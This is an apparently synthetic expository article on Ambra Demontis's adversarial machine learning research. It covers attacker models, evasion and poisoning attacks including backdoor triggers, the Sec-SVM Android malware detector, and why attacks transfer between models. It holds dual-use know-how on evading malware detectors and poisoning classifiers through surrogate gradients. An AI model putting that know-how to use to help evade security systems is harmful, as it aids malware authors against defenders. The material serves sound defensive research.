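# Ambra Demontis on the security of machine learning

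## Who Demontis is and how she models an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to build systems that resist such attacks. The field grew largely out of spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli recount this work in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in malware detectors, fingerprint readers and image recognition.

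Ambra Demontis is an assistant professor at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia. According to her university biography, she received a doctorate in electronic engineering and computer science in 2018. She co-chaired AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, from 2019 to 2022, and she chairs TC1, a technical committee of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR). She belongs to the university's Pattern Recognition and Applications Lab, which Fabio Roli directs and where Battista Biggio is a full professor. Much of the framework she uses comes from Roli and Biggio.

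Almost all her papers have several authors. She is first author of two that set out much of her position. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) redesigned a detector of Android malware, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) examined why an attack prepared on one model often works on another. She is third of six authors on *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which the magazine *Computer* published in March 2024, and fifth of eight on *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks. *Wild Patterns* is not her paper, though Biggio and Roli thank her and Marco Melis for its experimental results. Her published record mainly concerns classifiers, and her positions should not be read as positions on large language models.

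### Classifiers and the ways to attack them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, such as "spam" or "legitimate". It first turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. A simple spam filter might use one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

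f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If f(x) is zero or more, the filter marks the email as spam. Training means choosing w and b to make the loss small on a set of labelled examples. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's outputs get further from the correct labels.

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model, but an attacker can hold the model fixed and calculate how the loss would change if the input changed slightly. The result is the input gradient, a list with one entry per feature that gives the direction and rate of change. The attacker can use it to work out how to fool the model. With a linear classifier, the attacker can see how to change each feature directly from the weights. A neural network requires a new calculation for each input, but standard training software already does that sort of calculation.

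An evasion attack uses such information (or plain guesswork) to change an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack happens earlier, in the training data. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds in the poisoning article, using a classifier that separates dogs from parrots:

- Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse in general. The attacker might swap labels on some of the training images, which drags the boundary between the classes out of place.
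- Targeted poisoning leaves the model accurate on almost everything, but one particular dog, chosen beforehand, comes out as a parrot.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a trigger. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a small share of the training images and labels them all "parrot", and afterwards any dog with a yellow sticker is a parrot.

Backdoors are hard to detect because the model passes ordinary tests. Gu and colleagues, who introduced the sticker method, used it to make a traffic-sign classifier classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

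### Goal, knowledge and capability

A classifier's security can only be judged against a specified attacker, which the attacker model describes. The model builds on a taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues, who asked in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure at all and went on to sort attacks by their influence on the training data, the kind of harm they do and how specific their targets are. Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned the taxonomy into a procedure for designers in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in 2014). They added a systematic account of what the attacker knows and required each assumption to be explicit enough to simulate. Demontis and colleagues adopt this model for Android malware.

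The model starts with the attacker's goal, which can be to violate integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity violation gets something malicious, such as malware, past the system without disrupting its normal operation. An availability violation disrupts the system for legitimate users, for instance by making it flag harmless apps as malware. A privacy violation extracts confidential information about the system or its users. The attacker may target one particular sample or victim, or accept success against any.

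The four main components of an attacker's knowledge are the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (the weights, in a linear classifier). An attacker who has all four can mount a white-box attack. If the attacker has less, the attack is black-box, although Biggio and Roli keep that term for attackers who start with almost no knowledge and call the cases in between gray-box. They doubt that anyone starts with none. For example, someone attacking a malware detector already knows that it looks for malware. The attacker still needs to find out whether it analyzes a program's code or its behavior when it runs, because inserting code that never executes has no effect on the second type of detector.

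Capability covers which data the attacker can change and by how much. Control over test inputs allows evasion, while the ability to change training data allows poisoning. The limits depend on the application. Malware must still work after the attacker disguises it, and a spam email must still advertise something. For images, researchers usually express the limit as a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest total change the attacker may make.

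With these three parts fixed, the attacker's best move becomes the solution to an optimisation problem:

D* = arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is the set of samples the attacker begins with, and Φ(D) contains every altered version that the attacker's capability permits. θ is the attacker's knowledge. The function A scores how well an altered set D′ serves the attacker's goal, and D* is the set with the highest score. The formula covers both evasion and poisoning, but poisoning takes much more computation because the attacker must work out what the model would have learned from each candidate change.

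### A spam filter, worked through

Biggio and colleagues apply the whole procedure to a linear spam filter with one feature per word. The spammer's goal is to get as much spam as possible classified as legitimate, which is an integrity violation with no particular target. They assume the spammer knows the features, the type of classifier and every weight. Access to the training data would add nothing, since the weights already determine what the filter does. The spammer can alter any spam email at test time by disguising words or inserting new ones, up to a fixed number of words per email, but cannot alter legitimate emails or the training data.

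The best attack is then easy to find. The spammer goes through the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, until the allowance runs out. Along the way, he disguises each word in the email that counts towards spam and inserts each missing word that counts against it. Suppose "winner" has weight 2, "free" has weight 1, "meeting" has weight −1.5 and the constant b is −0.5. An email containing "winner" and "free" scores 2.5 and goes to the spam folder. Writing "w1nner" lowers the score to 0.5, which is still spam, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −1, which the filter accepts, so the spammer needs two changes.

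Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker that requires a different model. A company floods a customer's inbox with spam that mentions a competitor's name, until the filter learns to associate the name with spam and starts to discard the competitor's genuine promotions. The company's goal is to block legitimate mail, and its capability is to influence the training data. It needs to know little more than that the filter learns from incoming mail. A defence against the word-swapping spammer would do little to stop this attack.

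### The security evaluation curve

How much the spammer may change is a guess, so it makes little sense to test a filter at one value only. A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against increasing attack strength, such as the number of altered words, the size of ε or the share of poisoned training data. Take two invented filters that raise equally few false alarms:

| Words changed per email | Spam caught by filter A | Spam caught by filter B |
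|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 35% |
| 20 | 60% | 5% |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the top row of the table, but the strong reason to choose filter A appears only in the other rows.

Real filters behave similarly. Biggio and colleagues combined two learning algorithms with four vocabulary sizes to make eight filters, then trained them on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, and a logistic regression model with 20,000 words performed best throughout. But changing 30 to 50 words was enough to get all the spam past every filter.

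Sometimes an attack even reverses the order of preference. The same paper describes poisoning a detector of abnormal network traffic by adding manipulated packets to its training data. The setting that had performed slightly better without an attack became the worse choice once about 1% of the training data was poisoned. The other setting's performance barely changed until the share passed 30%. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy without an attack would have chosen the wrong one, unless they were sure that no attacker could poison even 1% of the data.

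Biggio and Roli use the curve to argue against a common practice in research on images, looking for the smallest change that fools a model. That change shows how sensitive the model is, but a real attacker will use whatever room they have to make the misclassification as confident as possible. In their example, from a study Demontis co-wrote on the iCub humanoid robot, a defence that rejected unfamiliar-looking inputs helped against small perturbations but not larger ones. Testing it only at one low strength would have overstated its effectiveness.

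### Reactive and proactive arms races

Security work is usually reactive, and spam is again the best example. In Biggio and Roli's account, spammers first misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Around 2005 they began to put the text inside images, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images, much like the noise in the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep bots out, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features. In this reactive arms race, attackers study the defence and get around it, and designers study each new attack and patch the system only after the attack has worked on someone.

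In a proactive arms race, before deploying a system, the designer works out which attacks are plausible, simulates them, adds countermeasures where the damage warrants it, and repeats the process. The attacker model makes this practical because it defines attacks precisely enough to run. Biggio and colleagues expect the race to continue, but with each round taking longer because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a hole.

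Demontis and colleagues explicitly take the proactive approach. They simulate evasion attacks on an existing Android detector and design a learning algorithm with those attacks in mind, considering security both during training and when choosing settings.

The case for being proactive is good but not absolute. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a chapter from the same line of research, acknowledges in a footnote that a reactive learner can compete with proactive security in certain abstract models. Biggio and Roli also allow that reacting may be more convenient in some applications, and recommend detecting new attacks promptly and retraining frequently. Simulation is also limited because designers can simulate only the attacks they have thought of. Biggio and Roli call the rest "unknown unknowns" and regard them as the field's main open problem.

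### Why not keep the system secret?

If knowledge makes attackers stronger, a designer can try to withhold it, which engineers call security by obscurity. The designer can refuse access to the model, randomise its answers or choose a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer. Security by design is a harder standard to meet, because the system has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

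A malware detector from 2013 shows why the Cagliari group prefers the harder standard. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files around a nonlinear classifier and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinear transformation protected the detector because it was "mathematically hard to invert". Biggio and others, including Šrndić and Laskov, then showed that an attacker can evade nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, without inverting the transformation. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, so the low success rate in their original test was due to a weak attack and not, as they had thought, a strong defence.

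Hiding the gradient doesn't help much either. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker can train a surrogate model, attack it, and use the result against the target. Cinà and colleagues take a similar view of poisoning, describing reliance on the attacker's ignorance as an "additional (but not substantial) protection mechanism". They don't reject secrecy outright, since the same article recommends collecting training data at varying times and places, which works partly by making the process harder to predict. But a designer who relies only on such measures doesn't know what will happen once the secret gets out.

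### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many people in the field think this standard models the wrong attacker. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients or the optimised inputs of the research literature. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training set, and in a small sample of the others the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that attackers choose whatever takes little effort or money, and that a defence which works only against poorly informed attackers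 is still valuable because such attackers are more common. They write of the claim in their title, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later papers have added to the objection. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners guard the parameters closely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection and adds that outsiders can't freely query such systems either. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks that need only queries do worse against commercial cloud services than the published success rates of over 95% suggest. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that defenders can handle many of the documented cases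 with measures outside machine learning, such as auditing a model's predictions.

In the Android paper, Demontis and her co-authors concede that an attacker is not very likely to learn the trained parameters. They run the white-box test anyway because it gives an upper bound on the damage, against which they can compare weaker and more realistic attackers. The bound is useful even if no such attacker exists, because if a detector holds up when the attacker knows everything, its designer needn't guess how much a real attacker will find out.

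The argument also depends less on gradients than the slogan suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) supposes that an attacker without gradients would follow a similar strategy, trying random changes and keeping the best, so the gradient would mostly save time. The attacker model does not require full knowledge of the system either. When Biggio and colleagues tested a system that checks both face and fingerprint, they assumed an impostor who knew only whose identity to claim and which traits the system measured. A perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised the chance of wrongful acceptance from 0.1% to about 70%.

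The bound has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on finding the strongest attack. The designer can do this exactly for a linear spam filter, but for a deep network the search may miss the strongest attack and make the model look safer than it is. The second weakness is more serious. A white-box test removes every limit on what the attacker knows but keeps the limits on what the attacker can change. Most of the 9,000 pages in the phishing data were not slightly altered versions of familiar ones, so a curve drawn over small alterations puts no bound on them. Giving the attacker more knowledge would not fix this, because the fault is in the assumed capability. Apruzzese and colleagues propose applying the Cagliari group's own categories of goal, knowledge and capability to the whole system around the model, and counting the money and human effort each attack takes.

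## Designing a malware detector to resist evasion

Linear classifiers are well suited to testing security by design because a designer can calculate the strongest attack on them exactly. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a 2017 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2019, applies this approach to Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware. Demontis and colleagues, including two of Drebin's creators, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck, attack Drebin and then change how it learns so that an attacker has to alter more of an app to evade detection.

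Drebin dates from 2014 but is still a sensible baseline. In *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025) compared simple models on Drebin-style features with a recent detector built around a large pre-trained neural network. In tests that involved no attacks, a linear model like Drebin's reached 96% accuracy, against 97% for the neural network.

### How Drebin scores an app

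Drebin reads an app's compiled code and manifest without running the app. The manifest is a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. From the code and manifest, Drebin collects strings of eight kinds, including requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses. Each distinct string becomes a feature, equal to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. For example, an app that asks to send text messages has a 1 for that permission. A large collection of apps yields more than a million features.

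The score is f(x) = w·x + b, as in the spam filter. Because every feature is 0 or 1, this is the sum of the weights of the features present, plus b. Drebin classifies the app as malware if the score is zero or more. The calculation is light enough to run on a phone, and Drebin can list the features that contributed most to its decision.

Drebin learns the weights with a support vector machine (SVM), which minimises

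½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malware and −1 if it is benign. The sum is the loss, and an app adds nothing to it if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The first term penalizes large weights overall, and C sets the balance between this penalty and the loss.

This formula lets a few weights become much larger than the rest. If a handful of features separate malware from benign apps well, the SVM will rely on them. That works as long as nobody changes their apps in response. But an attacker who knows the weights can start by changing the features with the largest ones, as the spammer did, and each of these changes moves the score a long way.

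### Putting a limit on every weight

Suppose an attacker changes K features, turning x into x′. The drop in score per change is

[f(x) − f(x′)] / K = w·(x − x′) / K

The constant b cancels out. Changing a feature can lower the score by no more than the absolute value of its weight, so the total drop is at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Divided by K, that sum is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

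[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ max |wⱼ|

The largest absolute weight therefore limits what the attacker gains from each change. To make evasion more laborious, the designer can keep that weight small. Demontis and colleagues do so with Sec-SVM, which minimises the same formula as an ordinary SVM under one extra condition, a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

w_lb ≤ wⱼ ≤ w_ub

After each small training step, the algorithm moves any weight that has crossed a bound back to that bound. The problem stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is best only among nearby ones.

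Other researchers had already tried to spread the weights more evenly, relying on intuition. One method trains many SVMs on random parts of the data and averages their weights. For comparison, Demontis and colleagues built such an ensemble from 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half the features. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

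If an app scores +4, an attacker can make it pass as benign against the ordinary SVM with two changes worth 2.5 each, which lower the score to −1. Against the ensemble, four changes lower the score to exactly zero, which still counts as malware, so the attacker needs a fifth. Against Sec-SVM, eight changes lower it to zero, so the attacker needs nine. These are minimums because they assume that every change alters a feature with the largest weight.

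The example also assumes that the app starts at +4 under all three classifiers, which it may not. Dividing every weight and the constant by five would shrink the largest weight without altering any decision or the number of changes the attacker needs. Training discourages such rescaling because the loss penalises any malware that scores below 1, but testing is still needed to measure how much the bounds help.

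### Security against sparsity

As the bounds on the weights tighten, more weights reach the upper or lower bound, and almost every feature has a small influence on the decision. A sparse classifier, in which most weights are zero, needs less memory and processing time, and its decisions are easier to explain. But it is easy to evade, because an attacker needs to change only a few features. The designer of a detector for a phone has reasons to want both sparsity and resistance to evasion, but can't fully have both.

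Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, explain when to bound the largest weight. They draw on a result by Xu and colleagues, who showed that an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to one trained against worst-case noise in the data. Each kind of noise has a matching penalty. If an attacker prefers slight changes to many features, as with the pixels of an image, the matching penalty is the ordinary SVM one. If the attacker wants to change as few features as possible, as with words in a spam email or features of an app, it is a penalty on the largest absolute weight.

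The same paper proposes a compromise, the octagonal regularizer, which replaces the usual penalty with

(1 − ρ) Σ |wⱼ| + ρ max |wⱼ|

Raising ρ, a number between 0 and 1, favours security over sparsity. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the classifier that penalised only the largest weight lost performance most slowly under attack. The octagonal version was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. Each run used only 500 training samples.

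Sec-SVM's bounds also need values. Demontis and colleagues choose the settings that maximise

accuracy + λ × security

Accuracy here is the share of malware detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign apps. Security is the same share under simulated white-box attack, averaged over increasing numbers of changed features. They set λ, the weight on security, to a cautious 0.01, so detecting 50 percentage points more malware under attack counts only as much as detecting half a point more without one. Security therefore mostly affects the choice between settings that perform about equally well on unmodified apps.

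### What the bounds achieved

The main dataset held 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of 10 runs, the researchers drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them and gave the other half to a simulated attacker who lacked the real training data. The remaining apps formed the test set. The researchers kept only the 10,000 most informative features, which hardly affected Drebin's accuracy, and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate throughout.

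Without an attack, the ensemble did best, detecting more than 96% of the malware. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind, so the bounds reduced detection only slightly. Under white-box attack, changing two features lowered the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while lowering Sec-SVM's that far took fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5.

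The chosen bounds also allowed larger weights for suspicious features than for reassuring ones, so the simulated attacker tended to remove features from malware instead of adding harmless ones. Removing features can break the app, while adding them is usually safe because an unused permission doesn't affect what the app does. The count of fifteen changes doesn't include the extra difficulty of removing features.

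The researchers also tested the case of an attacker who knew nothing about Drebin and only ran malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying. Detection stayed at 90% or more, because DexGuard leaves the manifest and many system calls readable.

### Where the method stops working

Demontis and colleagues call their approach "clearly not bulletproof". Drebin analyzes code without running it, so an app that encrypts its code thoroughly or downloads the harmful part later can evade detection whatever Drebin's weights are. Mimicry is another limit, because after enough changes a malicious app's features almost match those of benign apps, and no learning algorithm can then tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues expect such extensive changes to be difficult to make without breaking the app or leaving traces, but they did not build modified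 apps to test this.

Both problems come from the choice of features. One possible remedy is to use only features that are hard to remove, but a version of Sec-SVM restricted to the manifest detected significantly less malware even without an attack. The researchers suggest that a designer who knows which features are harder to manipulate could allow those features larger weights, but they doubt that such features are easy to identify.

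They also admit that Sec-SVM may perform unsatisfactorily against well-informed attackers, and recommend retraining often and collecting more varied data to keep attackers from learning enough about the system. This advice is somewhat at odds with a method meant to withstand an attacker who knows how it works, and it may not help much. The well-informed attackers they describe include someone who has never seen the real weights or training data and has only a similar collection of apps, the list of features and the learning algorithm. Such an attacker could train a new surrogate model after each retraining. Retraining would probably do more against someone who finds one successful disguise and keeps reusing it.

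### Tests on working apps

The 2017 experiment altered lists of features, but a real attacker has to produce an app that still runs. Inserting one piece of code can also add dozens of features, so the number of changed features may be a poor measure of effort. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, tested this with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Every malicious app that their software managed to modify evaded both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the resulting apps were close in size and similar statistics to those that evaded the ordinary SVM. They conclude that counting features "overestimates" Sec-SVM's robustness.

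Their results also suggest that limiting the weights can reduce detection more than the 2017 paper found. Of 5,952 unmodified malicious apps, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM only 4,108 (69%). They had limited the weights to 0.25, half the average maximum in the 2017 paper, and part of the gap could come from the detectors' thresholds. Even so, the small loss in detection that Demontis and colleagues found doesn't hold for every dataset and setting.

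The attack proved less practical than it seemed. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Biggio and Roli but not Demontis, ran the original software on 100 malicious apps. The software built four modified apps for Drebin, none of which worked, and none for Sec-SVM. After repairs, the attack evaded both detectors every time, but a sizeable minority of the apps tested no longer behaved quite as they had before.

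Scano and colleagues then used a more precise attack of their own, which also always succeeded with full knowledge of the detector. It changed an average of 1.0 feature for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, and 46 of the 50 apps they ran kept their original behaviour. An attack on feature lists alone, of the kind used in 2017, needed the same average number of changes. Counting features can therefore be a fair measure of the least an attacker has to change. Bounded weights also kept much of their relative benefit, since Sec-SVM required about six times as many changes as Drebin, close to the earlier 7.5. But software that makes changes automatically can easily make six. When the attack could only query the detectors and could make up to 300 modifications, it evaded each of them for about 95% of the apps within ten queries.

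A 2025 competition on robust Android malware detection shows more fully how detection declines. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry, a sequence of neural networks trained in different ways, and reports the other entries' results. The entries were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and had to detect malware from 2020 to 2022 with at most 1% false positives. The attacker knew the detector's features and could see its scores.

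| Features the attacker could change | Drebin | Sec-SVM | DeepTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 11% | 34% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

Sec-SVM came second at 100 changes, which is respectable for a linear method from 2017, and it lost only two points of detection when there was no attack. But it missed about 85% of the malware once the attacker could make 25 changes. On malware that the organisers had modified as working apps, Sec-SVM detected 12%, Drebin 4% and DeepTrust 78%. But DeepTrust's design relies partly on the attacker not knowing which network made the decision, and the competition didn't test it against an attacker who knew.

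Bounded weights may be more useful in combination with other defences. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program that needs only the detector's verdicts. With a surrogate of the same type as the target and 20 queries per app, the program got 98.2% of the malware past Sec-SVM and 99.1% past the ordinary SVM, so the bounds alone made almost no difference. They then retrained both detectors on attacked samples, a defence called adversarial training, and tested them against a white-box version of the program.

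When the training samples came from an older attack, the program evaded the ordinary SVM 99.9% of the time but Sec-SVM only 48%, while the older attack did about as well against each. When the samples came from the program, both attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time against the ordinary SVM and 9% against Sec-SVM. The bounds thus made a large difference only where retraining had left the ordinary SVM with almost no protection. McFadden and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave less protection when the attacker could make kinds of modification that the training had not covered.

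## Why an attack on one model works on another

Some of the attacks on Drebin and Sec-SVM used a surrogate model in place of the detector. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that such attacks often succeed against the target, even when the two models are of different types, but they had little idea when to expect this. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both evasion and poisoning. The paper was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2019.

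Their attacker knows which features the target uses but not its training data or learning algorithm, and he cannot query the target. He has to train his surrogate on similar data he gathers himself.

### Evasion, poisoning and the bilevel problem

Both attacks fit the optimisation problem in the attacker model. For evasion, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

max ℓ(y, x′, w), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

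where ℓ is the loss, y the correct label and w the model's weights. Without access to w, he uses the surrogate's weights. He computes the input gradient, moves the input a step in that direction, pulls it back if it has left the permitted region, and repeats until the loss stops rising. Demontis and colleagues let the attack use the whole budget instead of stopping at the first misclassification, because an input that the surrogate gets confidently wrong is more likely to fool another model as well.

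In poisoning, x′ is a training example, and the attacker wants the trained model to do badly on clean data:

max L(D_val, w*), where w* minimises 𝓛(D_train ∪ {(x′, y)}, w)

L is the loss on a clean validation set, and 𝓛 is the function the learner minimises in training. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, because every change to x′ changes the weights the model learns.

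Retraining the model after each small step would take far too long. For models such as logistic regression, the attacker can use a shortcut. Training ends when the gradient of 𝓛 with respect to the weights is zero. If x′ moves slightly, the weights must shift enough to keep that gradient at zero, and the attacker can solve for the shift directly. This requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, about 785 of each for a linear model of the small images used in the experiments. The shortcut was not practical for neural networks, and Demontis and colleagues call efficient poisoning of this kind an open problem. They therefore poisoned neural networks only by transfer from other models.

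### How much of the damage carries over

Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g. The attacker doesn't know g, so he maximises δ·ĝ instead. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, his best choice is to go as far as he can in the direction of ĝ:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

The target's loss then rises by about

δ·g = ε (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

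where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A white-box attacker uses g itself, so the angle is zero and the loss rises by ε‖g‖, the most that the budget allows.

Suppose the input has two features, the target's gradient is (2, 0) and the surrogate's gradient points towards (0.6, 0.8). With ε = 1, the attacker adds 0.6 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second. Only the first change affects the target's loss, which rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A white-box attacker would put the whole change into the first feature and raise the loss by 2. The transferred attack therefore raises the loss by 60% as much as the white-box attack, and this ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

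Demontis and colleagues take two measures from this formula. The gradient size S is ‖g‖, which describes how vulnerable the target is regardless of which surrogate the attacker uses. The gradient alignment R is cos θ, which describes how well a given surrogate stands in for that target.

They also use the loss variability V, which isn't in the formula. V is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is trained on different samples of the same kind of data. When V is high, the loss has many small peaks that move with each new sample. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail against a target whose peaks are elsewhere.

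The formula for S depends on the kind of budget. If the attacker can change only a limited number of features, as with Android apps, S is the largest entry in the gradient. For a linear detector, that is the largest absolute weight. Sec-SVM, the defence from the earlier paper, limits this weight and so reduces S.

The derivation assumes the loss is linear near the input, which is reasonable for a small ε or a smooth model. It also ignores limits on individual features, such as the range of values a pixel can take.

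### Evasion favours simple surrogates

The main evasion experiment used the 8s and 9s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained target models on 5,900 images and surrogate models on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. They compared linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries (RBF kernels), logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

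They trained a simple and a complex model for each algorithm, where complexity means the capacity to fit the training data. They controlled it mostly through regularisation, the penalty on large weights. In the linear SVM, for instance, they set C to 0.01 for the simple model and 100 for the complex one.

For each of the five algorithms with usable gradients, the simple model had smaller gradients and was harder to fool in white-box attacks. Simple models also made better surrogates on average, most clearly at ε = 2. Surrogates trained on 20% of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images, did about as well as those trained on all of it. Attacks on complex surrogates tended to stop at a nearby local maximum after a barely visible change, while attacks on simple ones had to alter the digit more and were more likely to work on other models.

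As the formula predicts, the higher the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box attack, both in its perturbation and in the errors it caused. These correlations were statistically significant. R is also quick to compute because it requires no simulated attack, but the attacker in this setting can't compute it without the target's gradient.

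The Android experiment used 30,000 apps for training and 66,944 for testing. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove existing features. The main results were the same.

Random forests were much more robust in the Android app experiment than in the digit experiment. On digits, attacks crafted on most other models fooled them with small changes. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that shifts nearly every pixel slightly will probably cross some such threshold in every tree. On Android apps, the attacker changed only a few features, which were unlikely to affect all the trees.

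Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool most of these classifiers with "almost no knowledge of the model", provided he has a little similar data. But they assume the attacker knows every feature. That assumption is harmless for images, whose features are pixels, but Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out that security companies often protect malware detectors by keeping some features secret. They varied what the attacker knew about the features, algorithm and training data, and which features he could modify. They found an existing evasion attack less effective than earlier tests had suggested.

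### Poisoning favours surrogates like the target

For poisoning, the researchers trained on 500 digits plus as many as 125 poisoned ones, or up to 20% of the training set. Complex targets were again more vulnerable than simple ones trained with the same algorithm. But the best surrogate usually matched the target's complexity, because their gradients were better aligned. Simple logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception, and generally transferred better to linear targets.

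For poisoning, V mattered less than it had for evasion, and SVM surrogates with higher V even produced more effective poison. In a few cases, poison prepared on a surrogate did more damage than poison prepared on the target, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the attack find a better solution. Random forests were hard to poison, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates.

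The researchers repeated the poisoning experiment on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people. The classifier had to tell the most photographed person from five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. The table gives p-values for the difference between simple and complex surrogates in each experiment. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds were equally good.

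| Surrogate | Digits, evasion | Android, evasion | Digits, poisoning | Faces, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | <0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.21 |
| Ridge | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.75 |
| RBF SVM | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.11 |
| Neural network | <0.01 | 0.02 | not tested | not tested |

None of the differences on faces is significant. Demontis and colleagues suspect that the training sets were too small. Averaging over simple and complex targets may also have hidden differences. If the best surrogate is the one that matches the target's complexity, the advantages of simple and complex surrogates would tend to cancel out.

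The low values elsewhere show only that one kind of surrogate consistently did better, and in the SVM poisoning tests on digits, that was the complex kind. Each test also compares just ten runs, all from the same dataset, so it can't show that the result would hold for other kinds of data.

An attacker should choose a strongly regularised surrogate for evasion. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues advise finding out how strongly the target is regularised and regularising the surrogate to match, which requires more knowledge than the attacker in their experiments had.

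### Are simpler models safer?

Demontis and colleagues also advise designers to prefer simpler, more strongly regularised models, as long as these still perform their ordinary task well. But complexity and gradient size are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. In their results, for example, the complex logistic model had the largest input gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool, and nonlinear classifiers, which most people would call more complex than linear ones, generally resisted attacks better.

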